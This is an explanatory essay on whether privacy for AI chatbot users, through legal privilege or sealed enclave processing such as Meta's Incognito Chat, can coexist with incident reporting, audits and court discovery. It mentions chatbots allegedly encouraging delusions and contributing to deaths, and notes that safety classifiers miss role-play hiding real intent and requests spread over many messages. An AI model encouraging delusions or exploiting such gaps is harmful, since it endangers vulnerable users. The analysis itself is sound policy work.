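# Can confidentiality for AI users coexist with external incident reporting?

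## Kinds of confidentiality and kinds of outside scrutiny

People talk to AI chatbots about their health, debts, marriages and legal trouble. The company that runs the chatbot (the provider) normally keeps a conversation log, which contains the messages between the user and the system, account data and timestamps. Some lawyers, companies and privacy advocates want to shield the log, by law or by encryption, because of what people confide to chatbots. Regulators, auditors and researchers want to learn when AI systems do harm, and for some harms the log is the main evidence. Whether the two aims can coexist depends a good deal on what "confidential" means in a given rule and how much each outside body needs to see.

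In a hypothetical case, a man in his thirties talks to a chatbot most nights for seven months. He writes about his depression, his debts and his sister's drinking, and on two evenings he writes that he would like to hurt a former business partner. Then he dies by suicide. A regulator wants to know whether the system's safeguards failed, and whether they are failing for other people. An auditor wants to test the provider's claim that its system steers users in crisis towards help. A researcher who studies whether safeguards weaken over very long conversations wants this log and a few thousand like it, but does not need names. The police want to know whether the business partner was ever in danger and whether anyone at the provider saw the threats. The family's lawyer wants the full log, with the man's name and the dates, to argue in court that the chatbot contributed to his death.

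Such disputes already exist. Fortune (2025) reported on a lawsuit over a murder-suicide in Greenwich, Connecticut. The dead woman's estate says that OpenAI, which provides ChatGPT, declined to hand over her son's full chat history.

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, "contextual integrity". The theory describes any flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the kind of information, and the condition under which it is shared. Changing any of these creates a different flow, which needs its own justification. On this view, the invented log has no single correct level of secrecy, because sending it to the researcher without a name and sending it to the police with one need separate justifications. The information is also about the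 man's sister, who never used the chatbot.

### Four protections

A **duty of confidentiality** binds whoever receives the information. In *Against an AI Privilege*, the law professor Ira Robbins lists the usual recipients as lawyers, therapists, spouses and clergy. The duty benefits the client or patient, who can release the recipient from it by consenting. It also has exceptions. Counselling rules, as Cheon and colleagues summarise them, generally let a professional warn people who can prevent a serious and often imminent harm, and disclose as much as that requires. *Trends in Confidentiality and Disclosure*, a review for psychiatrists, describes a broad duty to patients, limited by a competing obligation to protect other people, and reports a trend towards more disclosure. A chatbot provider owes no such professional duty, but makes promises in its terms of service, which it can rewrite.

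An **evidentiary privilege** is a right to keep a communication out of legal proceedings even when it is relevant. The patient holds the privilege for psychotherapy, and according to the evidence treatise chapter *§ 40.03 Psychotherapist-Patient Privilege*, only the patient can invoke or waive it. The privilege binds courts and opposing parties, while a separate duty of confidentiality covers what a therapist says in everyday conversation. An official comment on lawyers' ethics published by the North Dakota Courts makes the same distinction for lawyers. The privilege applies where a lawyer might have to testify or produce evidence, and the ethical duty applies elsewhere. A privilege does not protect a communication if the holder waives it or an exception applies, such as the one for communications that further a crime or fraud.

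Danger to others can lift a therapist's duty of confidentiality without ending the privilege that protects the patient's words in court. *7.3 Privilege and Privileged Communication*, a chapter for counsellors, describes a patient, Gene Chase, who showed his psychiatrist, Kay Dieter, a list of people he had thought of murdering, including two FBI agents. Dieter took legal advice and concluded that she had a duty to break confidentiality and warn them. Prosecutors later called her as a witness against Chase. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that the privilege still covered what he had said in therapy, but upheld his conviction on other evidence.

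**Data protection law** gives rights to the person the data describe and binds the organisation that decides how to use the data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people see and delete their data and limits the purposes for which a company may use them. It creates no evidentiary privilege, as Robbins points out, and consent or a competing legal obligation can lift its restrictions. EFF, a digital rights group, noted that a US court hearing the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI had ordered the company to store consumer chats that users were trying to delete, even though nineteen US states and the EU protect a right to delete. The judge ended that general obligation in October 2025, but Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, noted that the logs OpenAI had already saved would stay accessible. The GDPR does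 not cover dead people's data and leaves member states to make their own rules, so in the invented case the man's rights may have ended while his sister's continue.

Legal protections for health information are easy to confuse. The American health privacy law, HIPAA, covers certain information held by certain organisations, and it permits disclosure under a court order or a qualifying subpoena. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* compares this with the separate privilege for psychotherapy, which may keep the same patient's words out of court. It adds that a company's contractual promise of confidentiality might not create a privilege.

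**Technical inability to read** is a property of a system, not a right that anyone holds. A provider can process a conversation inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a server designed so that the server's operator cannot read its contents. If the provider also keeps no readable copy, the conversation is sealed. The seal keeps out the provider's staff, thieves, and anyone with a warrant, since a court generally cannot make a company produce what it cannot access. A judge cannot lift the seal afterwards, but the International Center for Law & Economics mentions other ways around it: the copy on the user's own device, material that leaves the protected environment for long-term memory or human safety review, and a later decision by the company to weaken the design. In the invented case, the family might unlock the man's phone and give the log to their lawyer, while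 the regulator found nothing at the provider. The seal also has a drawback before the death. As Christakis (2026) points out in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, a provider that cannot see a conversation cannot step in to prevent harm.

### Three interests that go by the name "confidential"

Much of the writing on incident reporting uses "confidential" to describe protection for the person who files the report, rather than for the user. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) classifies reporting systems as open, confidential or anonymous, according to who learns the reporter's identity. Suppose an engineer at the provider reports the man's death to an outside body. A confidential channel keeps the engineer's name from the employer, but it doesn't protect the man's privacy if the engineer has pasted his log into the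 form. Deleting the man's name from the report, in turn, would not hide the engineer's identity.

A firm that reports on itself also fears punishment. Wei and Heim observe that a voluntary system meant for learning will fail if companies must report to an agency that might fine them for what they disclose. The usual answer is a use restriction, a rule that information disclosed for one purpose, such as safety, may not be used for another, such as prosecution. American aviation has such a rule. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects and de-identifies voluntary safety reports, and the regulator may not use them for enforcement, with some exceptions. This chiefly protects the person who reports. Passengers do not confide in an aircraft as users may confide in an AI, so the scheme had little reason to address a problem like the man's log.

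The provider also has trade secrets to protect, including the hidden instructions it gives its model, the threshold at which its software flags a message, and the results of its internal tests. A non-disclosure agreement with an auditor can protect all of these and still let the auditor read the man's conversations. Redacting his conversations does not help the provider keep its thresholds from a competitor.

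Because one word covers these interests, an institution can invoke one to protect another. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes *Cahoo*, a case in which Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency cited the state's confidentiality statute for unemployment records when it resisted producing core evidence of how its system had operated. The court ordered the agency to produce the evidence. The agency may have been concerned about real claimants' files, but a sound reason to withhold names may not justify refusing to explain how a system works. When a provider objects on privacy grounds, it is reasonable to ask whose privacy is at stake and whether removing the names would meet the objection.

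### Five channels to the outside

An *incident report* is an account, given to a body outside the provider, of an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, so a system that collects only reports of deaths will miss most of what there is to learn. A report meant to prevent a recurrence must explain how the failure happened, while one meant to hold someone responsible may need enough detail to verify the event and trace who was harmed.

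In a *third-party audit*, an outside body examines a provider's systems or safety claims using access the public doesn't have. *Researcher access* is less structured. The provider opens data or models to scholars, who study their own questions and usually intend to publish the results.

A *police referral* is a provider's disclosure of an identified user to law enforcement because of what the user wrote. Cheon and colleagues use their term "proactive referral" only when the company acts without a request from the state, which excludes responses to warrants. In the invented case, such a referral made sense only while the man was alive and writing about his business partner. American communications law already lets providers share information about an emergency with the authorities, but *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) notes that it does not clearly require them to.

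*Court discovery* is the pretrial process through which the parties to a lawsuit obtain relevant evidence, from each other and sometimes from outsiders.

| Channel | Needs a named user? | Needs an unnamed conversation? | Can work with only facts about the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Seldom, unless someone must trace the victim | Sometimes, to show how the failure unfolded | Often |
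| Third-party audit | Seldom | Sometimes, as a sample | Often |
| Researcher access | Seldom, unless the study links chats to later events | Usually | For some questions |
| Police referral | Always | No, a name is essential | No |
| Court discovery | When the case is about that user | When the case is about outputs in general | Seldom |

The rows are rough, especially the one for discovery. The family's lawyer needs the man's name. The newspapers suing OpenAI over its training process wanted the logs of a great many users instead, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) describes an order for those logs in de-identified form, with details removed or altered so that a record no longer readily points to a person.

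Police referral is the only channel that requires the user's identity. A regulator might learn much of what it needs from an aggregate report, which gives counts or rates over many conversations without disclosing any of them. Such a report could show how often the system missed signs of crisis last month, but a regulator who needs to know what the system wrote to this man on his last night has to see at least part of the conversation.

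### Where an ordinary chat stands now

Providers can usually read what their users write. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis compares ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and finds that all five companies can have people review consumer conversations for safety, quality, abuse enforcement or support. Chats that a reviewer has seen can be kept for up to three years after the user deletes them. Some users say they did not know about human review. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled people about review by outside contractors.

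Courts can order disclosure. On December 3, 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the release of the ChatGPT logs of the dead attacker who had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, except for passages on weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited privacy law in arguing to keep the logs secret. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the judge remarked that no individual or public body in the province had asserted any privacy interest. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, the American statute restricting disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. Someone could make a better argument in another case. Pfefferkorn (2026) does so in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, arguing that the Act covers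 prompts and responses and that police therefore need a warrant for them. OpenAI's policy already asks American law enforcement for a warrant or its equivalent before disclosing content.

People take four positions on how to respond to this situation. Some want a legal privilege for AI conversations, like the one for conversations with a lawyer or therapist. Others want providers to use engineering to seal conversations so that no one at the company can read them. A third group wants the law to require providers to report dangerous users to the police. A fourth wants providers to report what the system did and leave the user out of the report.

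## For and against a legal privilege for AI conversations

The best-known call for a legal privilege came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In June 2025 he wrote on X about the need for "something like 'AI privilege'" and said that "talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". A court had recently ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats in the New York Times's lawsuit. According to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*, the company complied at once but took more than three weeks to tell the public whose chats it was keeping. Altman was defending both his users' privacy and his company's position in the lawsuit, and critics doubt that a privilege would keep those interests separate.

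### Candour and fairness

A privilege keeps evidence from the courts, so anyone who proposes one has to justify the secrecy, usually by arguing that it encourages candour. Alexander Kolodin, a Republican lawyer in the Arizona legislature who sponsored a bill on AI privilege, told a committee that people who want good medical or legal advice "have to be able to have a full and frank conversation", which includes admitting what they did wrong (Sievers, *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can't keep pace*, 2026). People already make such admissions to chatbots. In August 2026 the Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026), described a growing number of Americans whose private chats had become public in court. If users come to expect that, the argument goes, they will leave out embarrassing or incriminating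 details that the chatbot needs to give the right answer.

The Supreme Court accepted an argument of this kind for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). A police officer had shot and killed a man on duty, then received counselling from a clinical social worker. The man's family sued the officer and asked for the counselling notes, but the Court held that a privilege protected them. Robbins reports that the Court relied on the fact that nearly all states recognised such a privilege and on a consensus among clinicians that treatment depends on confidentiality. The Court also refused to let trial judges weigh privacy against the need for evidence case by case, because patients cannot rely on a promise of confidentiality that a judge may later withdraw.

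Defenders of privileges add that courts lose less evidence than one might think. Roth and Wexler, in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, describe the theory that without the privilege, clients would mostly not have made the damaging statements, so there would have been no evidence to exclude. This argument is weak for chatbots because people already confide in them without a privilege, so a new one would exclude evidence that already exists. Robbins calls the likely gain in candour speculative for the same reason.

 

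Fairness is a separate and stronger reason for a privilege. If a defendant's good lawyer tests arguments on a chatbot, existing rules would probably protect the exchange, but if a defendant without such a lawyer types the same questions, the prosecution may read them before trial. Roth and Wexler, law professors at Berkeley and Columbia, point out that Americans in civil cases have no general right to a lawyer even when they face jail. Public defenders in San Francisco had so many clients that they risked jail for contempt rather than take more. People who tell a chatbot about their depression because they can't afford a therapist are in a similar position. Robbins accepts that cost and stigma lead people to use chatbots, but he thinks this points to gaps in services. Filling those gaps would not help someone whose conversation is already in evidence.

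### Arizona's one-sentence bill

Kolodin's bill, the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026), shows what a general privilege might look like in law. Its one-sentence operative text would make a conversation with an AI "privileged if the person would have been entitled to privileged communication" when seeking the same advice from a human professional. The House passed the bill 53 to 4 in February 2026. According to the bill tracker BillTrack50 (2026), a Senate committee held it on March 11, and it was dead by June 14.

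The sentence requires a judge to imagine a human professional in the chatbot's place. The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026) lists the privileges that Arizona already recognises, which cover lawyers, doctors, clergy hearing confessions, and behavioural health professionals. The privilege for behavioural health professionals lapses when the client's condition indicates "a clear and imminent danger to self or others". The fact sheet lists no such exception for doctors, although their privilege also covers mental disorders.

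In the invented case, the danger the man posed to himself might remove the privilege if a judge compared the AI to a counsellor, but the privilege might survive if the judge compared it to a doctor. His questions about debt would be privileged if he wanted legal advice, but probably not if he wanted help with a budget. Conversations on nights when he only wanted company might fall outside the bill, because he was not seeking advice. One log could therefore be only partly privileged, and someone would have to read all of it to find which parts.

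The bill also left "artificial intelligence" undefined. A background summary by the Arizona House of Representatives used a federal definition that covers machine-based systems that make predictions or recommendations, a much wider category than chatbots. The bill did not settle who could claim the privilege or whether review by the provider's staff would defeat it. Kolodin wanted courts to work out such details because he thought a part-time legislature was too slow to keep up with the technology. The bill would not have helped an Arizonan facing federal charges, because federal courts apply their own privilege law to federal crimes.

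### Robbins's objections

Robbins argues that recognised privileges share four elements: a trusting human relationship, an enforceable duty of confidentiality on the recipient, a communication made for the protected purpose, and a public interest that outweighs the lost evidence. He finds all four missing from conversations with AI. A chatbot, unlike a lawyer or therapist, has no licence that it could lose for betraying a confidence. Users also mix purposes freely, and Robbins doubts that courts could sort billions of such exchanges after the fact. On the public interest, he sees no evidence like the clinical consensus behind *Jaffee*.

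These objections differ in strength. A legislature could impose the missing duty on providers, with penalties for breach. It could not create a human relationship, but Kolodin's reason for privilege, that good advice needs full facts, does not obviously depend on one. Robbins replies that the law protects relationships, not functions, and that nobody proposes a privilege for calculators, though they can do an accountant's sums. His comparison with diaries is harder to answer, because a person who writes his worst thoughts in a notebook gets no privilege for them, and it would be odd if he got one by typing the same words into a commercial product.

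Robbins also warns of laundering, in which a party passes sensitive material through a chatbot and then claims privilege over it. Under existing law, a document that was open to discovery does not become protected when its owner gives it to a lawyer, and a legislature could apply the same rule to chatbots. That rule would not cover new writing, which is a greater risk. An executive who would once have put doubts about a product into a memo could discuss them with a chatbot instead, and under a broad privilege an injured customer might never see them.

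His objection about regulators is the most relevant to incident reporting. He argues that agencies need access to interactions with AI systems and that a blanket privilege would keep operational data from them. Providers could advertise a "confidential therapist" while avoiding scrutiny of how they designed it.

Robbins proposes confidentiality statutes instead of a privilege. They would cover settings where people predictably disclose sensitive things, such as crisis support or help after a sexual assault, and would limit what providers collect, how long they keep it and what else they do with it. Disclosure would remain possible in emergencies and serious cases, under a judge's supervision. Providers would have to publish transparency reports and submit to independent audits, and users would have enforceable remedies. Regulators could punish a company that falsely called its chats "privileged".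 In court, a judge could order redactions, restrict who may see the log, or read it privately first.

This plan is much more compatible with outside oversight than a blanket privilege, because it includes both audits and access. But users could not know in advance what a judge would later release, and the Supreme Court refused to impose that uncertainty on therapy patients. Short retention periods would also destroy evidence. If the provider in the invented case deleted chats after thirty days, an investigator would find only the last of the man's seven months of conversations.

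### What courts have decided so far

The leading ruling against protection concerns Bradley Heppner, a financial executive whom a grand jury indicted in October 2025 on charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write up possible defences. His lawyers had not told him to do so, though he later shared the results with them. FBI agents who searched his home seized about thirty-one of these documents.

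In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that prosecutors could read Heppner's exchanges with Claude. In the judge's view, the fact that Claude is not a lawyer was enough to defeat the attorney-client privilege. He added that the exchanges were not confidential and that Heppner had not sought legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. He allowed that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use the chatbot, it might arguably have counted as their agent.

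Rakoff found that Heppner could not expect confidentiality, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy reserved a right to disclose users' data to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities". On that view, a provider that tells users it may share their chats with a safety regulator weakens their claim to privilege. A law requiring providers to include conversations in incident reports could have the same effect.

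Roth and Wexler think Rakoff misread the law. They argue that the attorney-client privilege already covers some communications with people who are not lawyers, if those communications are necessary for obtaining a lawyer's services, and they do not ask for a new AI privilege. In the leading case, *United States v. Kovel* (1961), the court compared an accountant to an interpreter. It made no difference whether the lawyer or the client supplied the interpreter. A client who uses a chatbot to organise facts before meeting a lawyer might pass this test, while one who only wants a second opinion might not.

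They also reject the idea that a privacy policy settles the matter. A client has to take reasonable steps to keep a communication confidential, but they think the law does not expect people to investigate the technical fine print of an online service. They acknowledge that some courts require the outsider's help to be nearly indispensable, and that Heppner might have lost anyway. The argument would also not protect the man in the invented case, who was not preparing to see a lawyer.

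A separate rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material that people prepare for litigation. Rakoff confined it to material that lawyers prepare or request, or that reveals their strategy. Roth and Wexler answer that the federal civil rules expressly cover documents prepared "by or for another party", though an opponent can overcome the protection by showing substantial need. Federal courts disagree on whether a client's own materials qualify, and the Fifth Circuit has held that they never do.

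Two federal courts protected the chats of people who were representing themselves in civil cases. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan court held that a litigant's exchanges with a chatbot were work product that the other side could not obtain. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* dates that decision to a week before the one in *Heppner*. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado court took the same view in March 2026. Roth and Wexler note that the Colorado court's statement may not bind later courts, because the defendant had asked only for the name of the AI program, to check whether the program's confidentiality features protected the defendant's information.

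More protective rulings followed in June. In *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court read the disputed ChatGPT conversations privately and ruled that a non-lawyer's preparations for litigation can qualify as work product (Foley & Lardner, *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts*, 2026). The plaintiff still had to disclose which of the other side's documents had gone into ChatGPT (Kelly, Pencook and colleagues, *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats*, 2026). Within days, a New York court also protected AI work product (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, 2026).

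Later that month, in *United States v. Kim*, a federal judge in New York rejected a defendant's attempt to use privilege to block a warrant for chatbot exchanges. Roth and Wexler explain that investigators with a valid warrant can seize privileged material, but the privilege can limit what they read afterwards. Courts sometimes appoint an outsider to remove the privileged parts. All of these disputes concern people preparing for legal proceedings, so they offer little to someone who has confided in a chatbot about an illness or a marriage.

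### Whom a user's privilege would bind

Robbins is at least right that a full privilege for users, with no exception for safety oversight, would reach beyond the courtroom. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a company successfully used the attorney-client privilege to resist a demand from the tax authorities. If a regulator subpoenaed the invented man's log, the provider could object in the same way on his behalf, if the law allowed it.

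The privilege would not cover everything the regulator wanted, because *Upjohn* also established that a privilege protects communications, not the underlying facts. The provider would still have to disclose its flagging thresholds, its test results and whether an employee had opened the man's conversation. The chatbot's replies are harder to classify. They are the system's conduct, which a regulator has good reason to examine, but they often reveal what the user wrote.

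Providers can contest a regulator's demands without an AI privilege. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a British Columbia court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner for documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). A privilege would give providers another ground for such challenges.

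A privilege does not by itself forbid the recipient to repeat a communication outside court, including in a voluntary incident report. Arizona's bill imposed no separate duty of confidentiality on providers, so a provider could have sent an Arizonan's chat to a safety body, or given an auditor access to it, without breaching the bill. This leaves the user with less protection than the word "privileged" suggests, and leaves the provider free to volunteer the logs that make it look careful and withhold others until someone compels it to produce them.

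Mandatory reporting would conflict directly with a privilege, and legislators would have to decide which takes priority. They do not always favor reporting. Fischer (2026), in *AZ lawmaker vows to block forcing clergy to report confessed crimes*, describes an Arizona Republican who intends to keep blocking a bill that would require clergy to report ongoing child abuse disclosed in confession. House Bill 2410 would have extended the clergy privilege, among others, to AI.

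### Families and dead users

Roth and Wexler note that the attorney-client privilege survives the client's death and that only the client can waive it. After the client dies, the person who administers the estate can usually waive it instead. If an AI privilege worked the same way, the family in the invented case could waive it through his estate and use the log in court. The provider could not object, because the privilege would not belong to it.

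The Greenwich murder-suicide is more complicated because the ChatGPT user was Stein-Erik Soelberg, but the estate suing OpenAI belongs to his mother, Suzanne Adams. According to Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement to justify withholding the chats. Adams's estate could not waive a privilege that belonged to her son. If his own estate refused to waive it, or had no administrator, the chats might stay confidential, and OpenAI would benefit from a dead user's privilege.

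OpenAI's arguments in the Tumbler Ridge litigation show how a provider might use such a right. The company cited privacy law and a continuing police investigation as reasons to keep the attacker's logs secret. But The Canadian Press reported that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. The judge allowed only the redactions that the plaintiffs had requested. She refused to remove possible sexual content because a central issue was how ChatGPT had responded to a user who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

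She reached that result by requiring OpenAI to show compelling reasons that outweighed public access. A court that finds a communication privileged does not normally weigh the public's interest in reading it. An AI privilege that providers could claim on behalf of absent users might therefore have changed the outcome, at least for passages that no exception covered. A legislature could avoid this by letting only users and their estates claim the privilege, though living users would then need notice of each demand for their conversations and time to respond.

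### Exceptions that would leave reporting intact

If users could waive the privilege, they could report their own harm and many families could sue. But waiver would not support routine reporting, because regulators would see only cases in which the user knew something had gone wrong and was willing to share it. A victim who never used the chatbot would also have no privilege to waive.

The exception for crime or fraud would allow disclosure of conversations in which a user sought help with an offence. Roth and Wexler give the example of a suspect in recent Florida shootings who allegedly asked ChatGPT how best to conceal the crime. But many of the failures that regulators want to study involve no crime by the user, such as when a chatbot encourages a delusion or gives dangerous medical advice.

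An exception for imminent danger would let a provider warn people while they could still act. It would help less with learning from incidents, because investigators usually arrive after the danger has passed, and near misses may never qualify as imminent danger. It also works only if the provider can recognise danger from text.

A statute creating the privilege would need an express exception for safety oversight so that incidents could be reported. It could require providers to give a named regulator the relevant parts of a conversation, without the user's name where possible, and state that this does not waive the privilege against anyone else. American banking law already has such a non-waiver rule for banks that give privileged material to their supervisors. The statute would also need to bar the regulator from passing the conversation to prosecutors or the user's opponents in court,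 who could otherwise obtain the evidence that the privilege was meant to exclude.

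## Making conversations unreadable to the company

Even a carefully drafted privilege leaves the log on the provider's servers, where its safety depends on judges, employees and later legislatures. Some people would prefer that the provider never have a readable copy. Not having one could also make a privilege easier to defend because, as the International Center for Law & Economics observes, it is hard to justify hiding chats from courts while the company examines them for training or advertising.

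Meta brought the idea to a mass-market chatbot on 13 May 2026, when it announced Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and its Meta AI app. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) promises that nobody, including Meta, can read these conversations. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) traces the technology to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, and to Meta's Private Processing, which has handled WhatsApp message summaries and writing help since 2025. Before Incognito Chat, Meta received WhatsApp users' messages to Meta AI in readable form, but not their messages to other people.

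### How Incognito Chat works

When two people message each other on WhatsApp, only their phones hold the keys that decrypt the messages. A large language model is too big to run on a phone, so a server has to decrypt the user's question before the model can answer it. Meta does this inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, in its own data centre. The enclave runs on AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips, which block the rest of the server and Meta's administrators from accessing it.

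Suppose the man in the invented case opens an Incognito Chat and asks about his debts. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), a white paper that the company last updated in October 2026, the system works as follows:

1. His phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without identifying him.
2. The phone contacts a relay run by an outside company, Fastly. The relay strips out his internet address and forwards the request to Meta, which picks an enclave without knowing whose request it is.
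3. The enclave sends back an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the software running inside. The phone checks the signature and confirms that the software appears in a public log kept by another outside company, Cloudflare. If a check fails, the phone sends nothing further.
4. The phone encrypts the question with a temporary key that only it and the enclave hold. Meta's other machines carry the message but cannot read it.
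5. The enclave decrypts the question, runs the model, encrypts the answer and returns it.
6. The enclave clears its memory and writes nothing to disk. Because it keeps nothing, the phone has to resend the earlier part of the conversation with each new question.

When the man closes the app or locks his phone, the session ends and the chat disappears by default.

| Party | What it can see | What the design hides from it |
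|---|---|---|
| The user's phone | The whole conversation, until the session ends | Nothing |
| Fastly's relay | The user's internet address | The conversation |
| The enclave | The whole conversation, while it produces an answer | Which account sent it |
| Meta | Encrypted traffic, the use of the feature, and any web searches | The conversation, and who made each search |
| Cloudflare | Digital fingerprints of Meta's software | Everything the user writes |
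| Search engines | Search terms | Who made each search |

Meta's WhatsApp can tell that an account has used Incognito Chat, according to ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026). For some features built on Private Processing, Meta may also see the user's internet address once it has picked an enclave. If a reply requires current information, the model writes a search query of up to 100 characters, which leaves the enclave unencrypted and passes through Meta to a search engine. Meta does not attach the user's identity, and users can turn searching off, but a query about a rare illness and a small town could reveal a lot by itself.

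In a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, Will Cathcart, who runs WhatsApp, calls this "the equivalent" of end-to-end encryption. Christakis and Swire call it the closest available substitute. Unlike ordinary encrypted messaging, Incognito Chat depends on a chip manufacturer, the code inside an enclave and an independent relay.

### What the auditors found

Meta hired two security firms to examine Private Processing before building Incognito Chat on it. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from a twelve-week review, eight of them high-severity. The firm explained the worst ones in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), and several show how a genuine attestation can still be misleading.

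An attestation covers only what the hardware has measured. The system loaded some configuration files after that measurement, so a malicious Meta employee could have inserted a setting that made the enclave run hostile code and copy every message. The user's phone would still have received a valid attestation. The measurement also left out the tables that describe a server's hardware to its operating system. An attacker could have used them to add a fake device with permission to read the enclave's memory.

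Another flaw was that the attestations contained nothing to show they were recent, so someone who broke into one enclave once could have reused its attestation and keys indefinitely to run a fake server. Meta now ties each attestation to a random number from the user's phone. Before launch, it fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly, and chose to leave eight minor ones. Christakis and Swire report that it fixed all eight serious issues. Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws lay in Meta's implementation, not in the idea of an enclave, but expects other companies to make similar mistakes.

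The second firm, NCC Group, assessed the message-summary service. Its review took 115 person-days, according to CyberInsider, and heise online's *Writing Help* counts 21 findings. Christakis and Swire report that NCC Group confirmed from the source code that the service keeps no data. NCC Group also warned that users' anonymity depends on Meta not colluding with the relay. Both audits support the underlying system, but neither covered Incognito Chat as a finished product.

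They also cannot vouch for software that Meta installs later. A user's phone checks that the enclave's software is in the public log, but not that it is harmless. If Meta logged a version that copied conversations, phones could accept it, and users would depend on an outsider to examine it and report the problem. In May 2026 the security firm Secorizon looked at 40 sections of the log and found that 30 had only their first entry and 10 had never been started. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) notes that this casts doubt on the outside check at that time but does not show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

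### Sealed Mode, and what rivals offer

Two months before Meta's announcement, Christakis had proposed a standard for such conversations, which he called Sealed Mode. It has six elements:

- The provider does not train models on the conversation.
- Nobody at the provider reviews it, except in narrowly defined cases and with the user's consent.
- Any personalisation stays inside the sealed environment.
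- The provider draws no advertising signals from it.
- The provider keeps it only for a strictly limited time.
- Encryption enforces these limits, to a degree that suits the service.

Christakis and Swire judge that Meta's design meets all six elements of the proposal and goes further on personalisation, because Incognito Chat remembers nothing between sessions. The advertising element has the weakest support, because Meta's public documents do not address it. Christakis and Swire infer that the design meets it because Meta cannot build an advertising profile from text it cannot read.

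Because the assistant doesn't remember past chats, someone who wants help with a long illness or a lawsuit must explain everything again each time. Cathcart has said that WhatsApp may develop an option to keep some chats within Private Processing, according to askhoma's *WhatsApp Adds Meta AI Chats That Are Built to Be Fully Private*. That would make the product more useful but create a record that a court or regulator might seek.

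In October 2026, OpenAI introduced a different kind of privacy feature, Locked Chats, which puts chosen ChatGPT conversations behind a PIN. Tronco (2026) explains in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* that the feature does not change how OpenAI stores those conversations or uses them for training. 650 KENI's *ChatGPT Adds Ability To Hide Private Chats Using A PIN* (2026) adds that it is not end-to-end encryption. A locked chat is therefore hidden from someone else using the phone, but not from OpenAI or a court.

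ChatGPT and Claude also have temporary chats that stay out of the user's history, and Google's Gemini lets users turn off chat history and opt out of training, according to Good Morning America. These controls limit how a provider stores or uses a conversation, but the provider still receives readable text. OpenAI can keep temporary chats for up to thirty days for safety monitoring. In May 2026, Christakis and Swire left open whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI would follow Meta.

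### What can still be reported

Some safeguards still work when a conversation is sealed. The model inside the enclave can refuse a request or direct a suicidal user to a crisis service. Separate programs called classifiers also run there. They check questions and answers for harmful content and can trigger a refusal. The system can also temporarily block a user who repeatedly tries to get round the safeguards. All of these measures exist today, and none requires Meta to read anything.

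These safeguards act on the conversation but don't report it to anyone outside. Meta designed the system to hide even the amount of traffic between the classifiers and the rest of the enclave, because that might reveal what a classifier had decided. Classifiers also miss things, and Christakis and Swire give the examples of role-play that conceals a real intention and requests that build up over many messages. In the invented case, a classifier might detect a threat against the business partner one evening, but neither it nor the model could connect that threat with another one weeks later.

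A user can choose to send Meta an exchange that went wrong, which reveals only that exchange to the company. WhatsApp also lets people export a record of their interactions with Private Processing, showing what they sent, what came back and which software handled it. This record would be more useful to an investigator than a screenshot because it includes the attestation. But the user has to turn on recording beforehand, and the record leaves out messages that are no longer available, which is a serious limitation for chats that disappear by default.

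Like waiving a privilege, this works only when a user recognises a problem and chooses to share it. Someone whose delusion the chatbot has encouraged is unlikely to do either.

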